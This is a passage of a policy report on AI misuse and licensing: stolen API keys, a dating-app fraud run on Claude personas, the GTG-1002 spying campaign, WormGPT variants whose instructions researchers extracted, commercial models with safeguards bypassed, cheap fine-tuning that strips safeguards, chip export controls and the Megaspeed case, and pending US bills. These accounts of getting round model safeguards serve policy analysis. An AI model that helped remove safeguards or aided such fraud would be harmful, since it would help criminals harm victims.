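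Stolen keys also hide the thief, because the provider's records link the activity to the key's rightful owner. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic counted as targets. If a license required providers to report suspicious customers to the police, some of the first people reported would be victims of key theft.

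### Ordinary accounts and a hidden purpose

A provider may know that an account exists but misunderstand its purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that an app studio in China was using Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep talking. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, to make video calls and reassure users who had become suspicious.

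Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. No single conversation showed that the studio was selling the personas as real people, so a safeguard that checked one conversation at a time was unlikely to catch the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave its findings to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own records, but the company published app names and web addresses that outsiders can check.

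A license could require AI companies to find out what their large business customers sell. An employee who downloaded one of these apps would have seen that it promised human partners. But the studio got much of its access through resellers, and checking a reseller reveals little about its customers. Anthropic describes another account, opened with a randomly generated email address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Licensed developers could refuse to supply resellers that don't verify their customers, but they would still have to detect resellers that lie.

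Even a perfect check might only have moved the fraud to another model. Flirting by text message does not require a frontier model, and the studio already used a smaller model from another company to suggest replies to its human workers. App stores and payment companies are better placed to stop this kind of crime, because the studio needed them whichever model it used. They can still miss it, since the studio had designed its apps to hide some features during store review.

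Licensing helps more against attacks that need a very capable model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a spying campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the group with other hackers whom Anthropic banned. GTG-1002 used 30 recognized attack techniques, more than the median of 16, but some low-risk accounts used even more. The group stood out because it had Claude carry out many stages of the attack in sequence and make decisions along the way.

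Customer verification would have been only a modest obstacle to GTG-1002, because a state can create a convincing front company. Monitoring was more valuable because the group worked through Anthropic's servers, so the company had records of the attack and could close the accounts. Anthropic already monitors its models and voluntarily shares some findings. A license could require every frontier developer to do both and set a deadline for warning victims.

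### Customer verification by AI companies

Verifying every user in detail would be expensive and intrusive, and most people ask for nothing dangerous, so AI companies have begun to reserve some functions for customers they have checked. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic blocks plainly prohibited hacking requests on its most capable models and uses its Cyber Verification Program to handle riskier requests that defenders also make. A security consultant testing a client's network may need the same help as an intruder, so the provider has to know something about the customer as well as the request.

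Anthropic also thinks the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programs that vet both users and their institutions. Its filters are meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but researchers can use the same work on a new toxin to develop a painkiller or a poison. A license could require companies that sell the most capable models to run trusted-user programs, and could set common rules for admission. Otherwise each company decides which scientists to trust, and a small laboratory abroad may have nowhere to appeal.

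Verification also has to continue after approval, which requires records. According to Microsoft's complaint, the Azure service normally stores requests and answers for up to 30 days so that staff can investigate abuse. Approved customers with confidential data can switch this off. A hospital has good reasons to do so, but if a thief stole its key, Microsoft would have much less evidence. A licensing authority would have to decide which functions are dangerous enough to justify keeping records of confidential work.

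Closing an account often stops misuse only temporarily. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries, some of them at military institutes, covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for some requests that Claude would refuse. If all licensed developers had to meet common minimum standards, fewer closed models would be this permissive, but customers could still turn to open models.

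### WormGPT and its successors

In June 2023, a programmer began selling a chatbot called WormGPT on the website Hack Forums. It had no safeguards and could write fraudulent emails and malicious software. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that the chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021. Subscriptions generally cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

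WormGPT closed on August 8, 2023, after about two months, the same day the journalist Brian Krebs published the name of the man behind it. Its operators complained of too much media attention. Other sellers then used the name for their own products. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two of these and used prompts to extract their instructions.

| Product | First advertised | Underlying model | Company that could cut it off |
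|---|---|---|---|
| Original WormGPT | 2023 | GPT-J (open) | None |
| WormGPT variant sold by "xzin0vich" | October 2024 | Mixtral (open) | None if the seller ran it privately |
| WormGPT variant sold by "keanu" | February 2025 | Grok (closed) | xAI |
| Xanthorox | Reported in February 2026 | Commercial models | The companies selling access |

Two of the four products depended on closed models, though their sellers hid this or implied otherwise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* quotes an advertisement that calls Xanthorox a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". Google found that it used commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. The large AI companies that buyers thought they were avoiding could have cut the service off.

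The evidence that one WormGPT variant runs on Mixtral is stronger than the evidence that the other runs on Grok. A large part of the evidence for Grok is the chatbot's own output identifying its model, and such output can be wrong. For Mixtral, the leaked instructions named the model, and the chatbot gave technical details that match its design. Cato sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about such tools, though this doesn't make its findings false.

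A developer license could have affected the Grok variant if it had required xAI to look for customers who resell access to criminals. It would not have affected the original WormGPT, which was built on GPT-J, because that model has only six billion parameters, far too few for a license on frontier models to cover.

Sellers now have many more models to choose from. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used machine learning to trace how open models descend from one another and, starting from a small set of known examples, identified more than 11,000 without normal safeguards. It also found criminals sharing scripts for building cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. People also use uncensored models for erotic fiction and research, so not all of the 11,000 are criminal tools, but they save a criminal the work of removing the safeguards. An authority could order American hosts to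 delete the worst of them, though this would have the same limits as an order to delete K3.

### Which method criminals use most

In most of the publicly documented cases from 2026, criminals used closed models. This is weak evidence about what criminals do most often, because developers write many of the reports and can see only their own systems. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and says it chose the most notable and novel ones. Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale* notes that the cases in an earlier Anthropic report all involved Claude, though criminals probably used other models in similar ways.

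Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence, including attacks that Google's Mandiant unit investigated for clients. But an investigator who finds a fraudulent email on a victim's computer usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. If the criminal wrote it with an open model at home, the evidence of that is on the criminal's computer.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 criminals use closed models and another 1,000 run open models privately. If developers detect 20 percent of the first group and researchers find 1 percent of the second, the public will learn of 200 cases involving closed models and 10 involving open ones. Closed models would then account for 95 percent of the known cases but only half of the actual ones.

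Criminal forums provide some evidence that doesn't come from developers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found that sellers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums until late 2024, and that many people asked for free access. But it found surprisingly little discussion of anyone using the surviving products, beyond members recommending them to newcomers. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists AI tools that criminals advertised in 2026, but Sophos had not verified what the tools could do. An advertisement doesn't show that a tool works, and some buyers may be victims of fraud.

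The forum evidence suggests that specialized criminal chatbots are less important than their publicity implies. It is weaker evidence about skilled groups, which don't need to discuss their methods in public and can download an open model without buying anything. Police who seize suspects' computers could count how many contain open models, which would be better evidence than any developer's report.

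It is also hard to tell whether stolen access is more common than misuse of ordinary accounts, because the same people do both. Anthropic banned accounts belonging to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. When the affiliates broke into a company and found its AI keys, they used those too. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

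### Whether licensing is useless against people who break the law

Criminals ignore licenses, but they depend on suppliers who may comply with them. Harris estimates that hundreds or even thousands of organized groups worldwide might misuse AI, and that very few of them could train a model close to the best open ones. WormGPT's history supports him, since every version whose origin researchers have traced used a model that someone else had built. Licensing those suppliers can therefore affect what criminals are able to use.

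Small obstacles can also matter, especially to beginners. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a self-described critical paper, reports "compelling evidence" that safeguards make it harder for newcomers to use AI for crime on a large scale. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building spying software, though it did less well when the group concealed the purpose of the work. The extra effort may deter a teenager looking for easy money, even if a determined group accepts it.

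Without such obstacles, AI can make up for a lack of skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. In another case from that report, summarized in HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*, criminals used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organizations, including some in healthcare and emergency services. Guru and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between hackers' technical skill and the other measures of risk in their score. Their sample of 832 banned accounts is not representative, because they chose accounts with enough detail to analyze.

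Restrictions also drive away lawful users, and a burdensome check may drive away a larger share of them than of criminals. Suppose 100,000 people use a model that is good at finding software flaws, and 1,000 of them are criminals. The table compares a slow check with a quick one. Each deters half of the criminals, but the slow check drives away 60 percent of lawful users and the quick one drives away 10 percent.

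| | Lawful users | Criminals | Criminals as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Slow check | 39,600 | 500 | 1.2% |
| Quick check | 89,100 | 500 | 0.6% |

The slow check raises the criminals' share of users even though it halves their number. A larger share is not necessarily worse for the public, since 500 criminals can usually do less damage than 1,000. The greater harm is losing 59,400 lawful users, some of whom would have used the model to repair the flaws that criminals exploit. If most of the deterred criminals switched to an open model, the slow check could leave the public less safe than no check. A license should therefore be judged partly by how quickly an honest security worker can get access.

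### Criminal law, seizures and defense

Governments can prosecute people who misuse AI even if developers aren't licensed. Microsoft sued Storm-2139 under existing laws on computer intrusion, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. These laws apply to anyone who steals a key or breaks into a network, whatever model they use.

An American court can do little to a defendant who stays in Iran, but it may be able to act against the services that the defendant needs. Two of the group's web addresses ended in .org and .net, and organizations in Reston, Virginia, manage both endings. Microsoft cited this as one reason the Virginia court had jurisdiction. Criminals who sell AI tools to the public need websites, payment services and messaging channels, which authorities can act against even when they can't control the model. A group that runs a model only for its own use needs far fewer of these services.

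Seizures and public exposure work quickly, but their effects may not last. The original WormGPT closed within a day of Krebs's article, yet a later seller using the same name had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. Criminals also keep whatever a model made for them before their account was closed. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. The same would be true of malicious software that a criminal had already finished.

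Google acknowledges that there are "no direct mitigations" to stop attackers from developing their own AI tools, but it monitors the criminal market and uses what it learns to disrupt attackers' operations. Potential victims can also protect themselves. Anthropic says none of the hacking operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, fraudulent messages and their targets' outdated software, so the usual precautions still help, but companies have to act faster. In one case, an intruder went from a single stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

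Such defenses work against both closed and open models. Harris makes a similar argument about businesses that harm has to pass through, such as social networks and suppliers of biological materials. He wants these businesses to have duties, in addition to licenses for developers. A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether the customer used a licensed model, an unlicensed one or none.

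## Export licenses for AI chips and the Megaspeed case

A chip supplier, like a DNA company, can refuse a customer without knowing which model the customer plans to use. Nobody can track every copy of a model, but training a large one takes thousands of advanced chips, which are physical, expensive and available from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Licensing chips could in principle restrict foreign developers, companies that publish their weights and secret projects, because they all need the same hardware.

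*The Open-Weight Paradox* finds some support for this approach in history. Export controls have worked reasonably well on goods that officials can trace, but American controls on encryption software failed in the 1990s because people could copy the software, as they can copy model weights. Computing power is also concentrated, with the United States holding roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance by 2025 and China about 15 percent.

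### How a chip export license works

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded its controls on sending advanced AI chips to China, though unevenly. Whoever ships the chips has to apply for a license. This can be the manufacturer, a distributor, or a foreign company that re-exports the chips or passes them to someone else in its own country.

Officials consider some license applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, meaning they normally refuse them. They often apply this presumption to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides whom to list (Federal Register, 2025).

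After a sale, BIS can send agents to the buyer to check whether the chips are where they should be. The buyer can move the chips after the agents leave, so this end-use check only establishes where they were on the day of the visit.

A license requirement restricts exports only as much as officials want it to. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

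### Renting chips in another country

Export rules that apply to chip shipments may not cover customers who only rent the chips' computing power. In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly address whether this restriction covered renting out the chips' computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules because the seller ships nothing to the user.

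It therefore seemed that a Beijing company unable to buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them from a data center in Malaysia and train its model over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Renting was a large gap in coverage because rented chips train a model as well as chips the developer owns.

### The allegations against Megaspeed

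Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips and put them in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia.

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed was helping Chinese companies avoid the export controls. Officials suspected that it had sent restricted chips to China, which would have been illegal without a license. They also suspected that it rented chips abroad to Chinese customers, which was not clearly illegal then unless Megaspeed was buying the chips on those customers' behalf.

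The public evidence for physical smuggling is thin. An Arabic summary of the newspaper's report, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, describes an American export official's visit to a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia in September 2024. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes, so officials suspected that someone might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. But a new data center may have unopened boxes because nobody has installed the equipment. Officials had no conclusive proof that any chips had gone to China.

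UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remained its largest customer.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. The shareholder finding is compatible with the Financial Times report, since a lender or a dominant customer can influence a company without owning any of it, and a check of shareholders alone would not detect this.

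### What investigators and Congress have done

The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed in a joint statement in November 2026 that they were investigating Megaspeed (dpa-AFX, *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*). Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check with Singaporean police. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. As of early December 2026, prosecutors did not appear to have charged Megaspeed.

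Nvidia's "no sell" list may not have stopped its chips from reaching Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips, directly or through third parties, for eight months after the listing. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. If so, the department, which was supposed to enforce the rule, was partly responsible for the failure.

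On November 23, Commerce added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any diversion occurred. Anyone who wants to send these companies American technology now needs a license, which officials will presumably refuse.

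Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, and BIS disagree about how much the listing covers. McGuire noted that it omits the usual footnote covering foreign-made products that contain American technology. BIS rejected his reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip comes from, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

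Members of both parties asked why the listing took so long. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days. House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia had influenced the inquiry and whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had affected his decisions. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before House and Senate committees in early December.

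Even if Megaspeed did nothing wrong, the delay shows a weakness in chip licensing. Twenty-six months passed between the inspection in Malaysia and the listing. In that time, a customer with continuous access to the chips could have trained several large models, and blacklisting the supplier does not undo that training.

### How many chips smugglers move

Prosecutions give the firmest figures on smuggling, but they cover only the people investigators catch. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that, according to the Justice Department, smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025 by falsifying shipping papers. Tom's Hardware reports the arrest of a California man whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million worth. In their joint statement, the departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations of alleged smuggling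 worth billions of dollars in total.

At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips and $300 million buys 10,000. Estimates of the total number smuggled are much rougher. The Arabic summary cites unnamed experts who think smugglers have moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of banned chips into China, but it gives no period, method or precise range. At the same price, 200,000 chips would cost $6 billion. That fits the prosecutors' "billions", but so would totals several times smaller or larger.

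An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in a large training run. At that rate, even 5,300 chips, the smallest of these figures, could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in three and a half months in one data center. The largest Chinese training runs so far have used about that many operations. One successful smuggling network could therefore equip a serious developer, provided the chips all reached the same place.

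### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close the gap for rented chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

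Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data center that bought its chips for another purpose and later starts serving such customers. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may lose access to future exports.

Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting closed model weights, which was never enforced. The new rule shifts American export law further from licensing models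 toward licensing the hardware they depend on.

The new control begins at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. That equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The table shows roughly how long 750 chips would take to complete several jobs, again at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

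| Job | Operations | Time on 750 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 minutes |
| Training a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ | 1 year |
| Matching the largest Chinese training runs so far | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Training a model at the threshold in the American bill of 2025 | 10²⁶ | 11 years |

The threshold is low enough to make frontier training on unlicensed rented chips impractical, but it barely affects fine-tuning. 750 chips could also run about 30 copies of Kimi K3. BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centers, which share work over a network, so a developer cannot easily split a training run between them to stay under the threshold. Copies of a finished model do not need to exchange results, so a company that only wants to run a model could use several unconnected data centers.

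The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. BIS now claims its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. If courts accept this claim, past rentals to Chinese companies could be violations, and prosecutors might not need to show that a cloud company had shipped any chips to China. If courts reject it and also decide that BIS can't regulate computing services, BIS could still restrict the sale of new chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies, but it would have less power over chips already abroad.

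### Customer checks and location checks

The rule makes private companies responsible for much of the checking. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether companies from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

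Exporters are well placed to demand these records because data centers need their chips, but they can lose a sale by checking a buyer too closely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client and had avoided selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A Chinese developer could also rent chips through a reseller in a third country. The rule covers such indirect access, but a data center can report only the customers it knows about.

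Location checks address smuggling more directly. In one method, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away, much too close to be in China. A smuggler can make a chip seem more distant by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

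A location check would have shown whether Megaspeed's chips stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia, but chips that stayed there would have passed even if a Chinese company was using them to train a model. Governments therefore need to check both where the chips are and who is using them, since a customer check alone does not show whether a chip has been moved.

Congress may tighten chip restrictions. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers from both parties want to attach measures from four proposals, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the annual defense bill. The leaders of both parties in the House have supported including chip restrictions in the bill. The latest version of the OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese companies remote access to them. This would stop Commerce from approving sales of hundreds of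 thousands of chips, as it did in 2026, but it would also prevent officials from using sales as a bargaining tool.

### Safeguards built into chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* wants governments to put safeguards in hardware and leave models open. Its main example is FlexHEG, a proposed design that adds a second processor to an AI chip and encloses both in a tamper-proof case. The second processor could confirm that a training run had stayed below a certain amount of computation without revealing the model or the data. The paper proposes three initial rules:

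1. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a compute threshold.
2. The most capable models would run only on approved chips, which would prevent unauthorized copies.
3. Chips would report to an authority at regular intervals, and would lose some of their abilities if they missed a report. A chip without an internet connection could use a license that expired unless someone renewed it.

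Officials check export licenses mainly at the time of sale, but the third rule would let them withdraw a license years later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar proposal in 2025 for continuous licensing of the chips behind certain frontier models.

The rules fit open models less well than the paper suggests. A developer can't tie a published file to particular chips, because anyone can copy it to another machine. The second rule would work only if most chips blocked capable models from running without approval, which would amount to requiring a license to run software. The first rule would miss small changes, a problem the paper identifies in EU law. A ten-example fine-tuning job that undoes a model's safeguards would take about ten seconds on one H100, so it would fall below any practical threshold.

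The technology isn't ready for frontier models either. The paper notes that most existing systems for running software in a protected, verifiable environment depend on ordinary processors, which in one test ran language models about 12 times more slowly than AI chips did.

Governments could also abuse such controls by switching off chips to punish a company or suppress research, and foreign customers might refuse to buy chips that Washington could disable. The paper therefore recommends that several parties approve each shutdown, that outsiders audit a public log, and that the rules expire unless governments renew them. Requiring several approvals is sensible, but it would slow the response in an emergency, and the United States and China would have to agree on who holds the power.

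### What chip licenses leave uncovered

Chip licenses are most useful against new, large training runs. Moonshot estimated that the time between its major releases could double, which suggests that restrictions on computing power can slow a leading foreign developer. But they do not stop it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that DeepSeek produced R1, a strong open model, under severe export restrictions, and that developers without the best chips have a reason to learn to use larger numbers of weaker ones.

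Export licenses can do nothing about weights that developers have already published, and they can do little to stop people from running them, since a single server with eight new chips can hold Kimi K3. A smuggler can hide eight chips much more easily than 5,000, and many organizations already own enough hardware. Safeguards built into new chips would not change this for years, because data centers will keep using their old chips.

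The threshold for rented chips will also weaken as training becomes more efficient, like any fixed compute threshold. If efficiency triples each year, BIS would have to lower the threshold from 750 chips to about 83 within two years to keep the same limit on what renters can train. Many more data centers would then need licenses.

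## The licensing bills before Congress in late 2026

Export rules make chips harder to get, but an American developer that already has chips does not need permission to train or release a model. Several members of Congress want to change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop a dangerous model. Other members have proposed a shutdown power and a system of company charters, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Most of these proposals would not create a license, and they are clearest about the large American developers that the government can already reach.

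### Permission in advance and the power to block

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the bill would create a license in the strict sense. Independent organizations would verify the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. But a statute would also plainly authorize the requirement, and developers could read it beforehand, whereas Anthropic had no such law to consult in June.

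Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license AI companies as well as their products. Her National AI Charter Act, still a framework rather than a bill, is modeled on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to authorize any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Charters would require reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, after passing safety tests in isolated government facilities.

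A charter gives officials great leverage, because a company that loses it loses its whole business. But officials may rarely withdraw one, because every customer would suffer, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Congress would decide on charters for the largest companies, so a member could hold one up over an unrelated dispute. Many of the conditions have little to do with dangerous models. For example, companies would have to recognize unions, and they could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, so Amazon would have to choose between its data centers and its Nova models.

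The SAFE AI Act would create something close to a license. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the bill on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test their models, which would have to meet federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues write that the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous but would not have to approve each one.

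The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would license auditors but not AI developers. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act would set no binding federal safety standards, so Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills they discuss.

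The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The secretary could order developers to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

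Anthropic's draft sets the narrowest conditions for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the confidential text. The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

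Precise conditions make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. But nobody can yet estimate the risks a model poses well, and it is unclear how likely a harm must be to meet the conditions. If officials thought a model had a 2 percent chance of helping someone cause an epidemic, a court would have to decide whether that was "imminent". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. This objection has some force, because in June Commerce restricted Fable without having to show a risk of any particular size.

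Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for more. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, an outline he published on November 30 includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block models that fail independent tests. He also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

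Licensing and a power to block releases differ most when officials do nothing. Under licensing, a model can't be released until officials approve it, so a slow agency delays every developer. If officials can only block releases, a model goes out unless they object in time, so a slow agency lets dangerous models through. Officials would have to object to an open-weight model before its weights are published, so the approvals in MONITOR and the tests in SAFE would be more useful than a shutdown order after an incident.

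Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose permanently banning companies from building "superintelligence" and making them suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison. The ban would apply during development, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model private, but regulators would have to decide when an unfinished model had become too capable.

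### Thresholds by computation, cost and company size

The proposals use quite different tests to decide who is covered.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | License? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Yes, for releases | Advanced models; threshold unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No, but Commerce could block a release | Frontier models; threshold unclear |
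| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, revision outlined in November | No, but Commerce could suspend development | More than 10²⁶ operations, with duties that vary by company size |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23 | No, but DHS could order a shutdown | More than $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million in revenue |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework | Yes, for companies and high-risk systems | "AI companies", which the framework does not define |
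| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately | No, but the government could block release or use | Very large models, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |

Hashim and colleagues give no threshold for MONITOR or SAFE. Schiff's announcement refers to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers to frontier models. Both descriptions are vague enough that they could fit either five companies or fifty.

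FRONTIER's definitions are more exact, at least in the July version. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later "substantial modification", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting its training into two stages. Trahan outlined a revision on November 19 but had not published its text a week later, so the threshold may change.

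The Kill Switch Act sets two dollar thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The computing used to train the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year.

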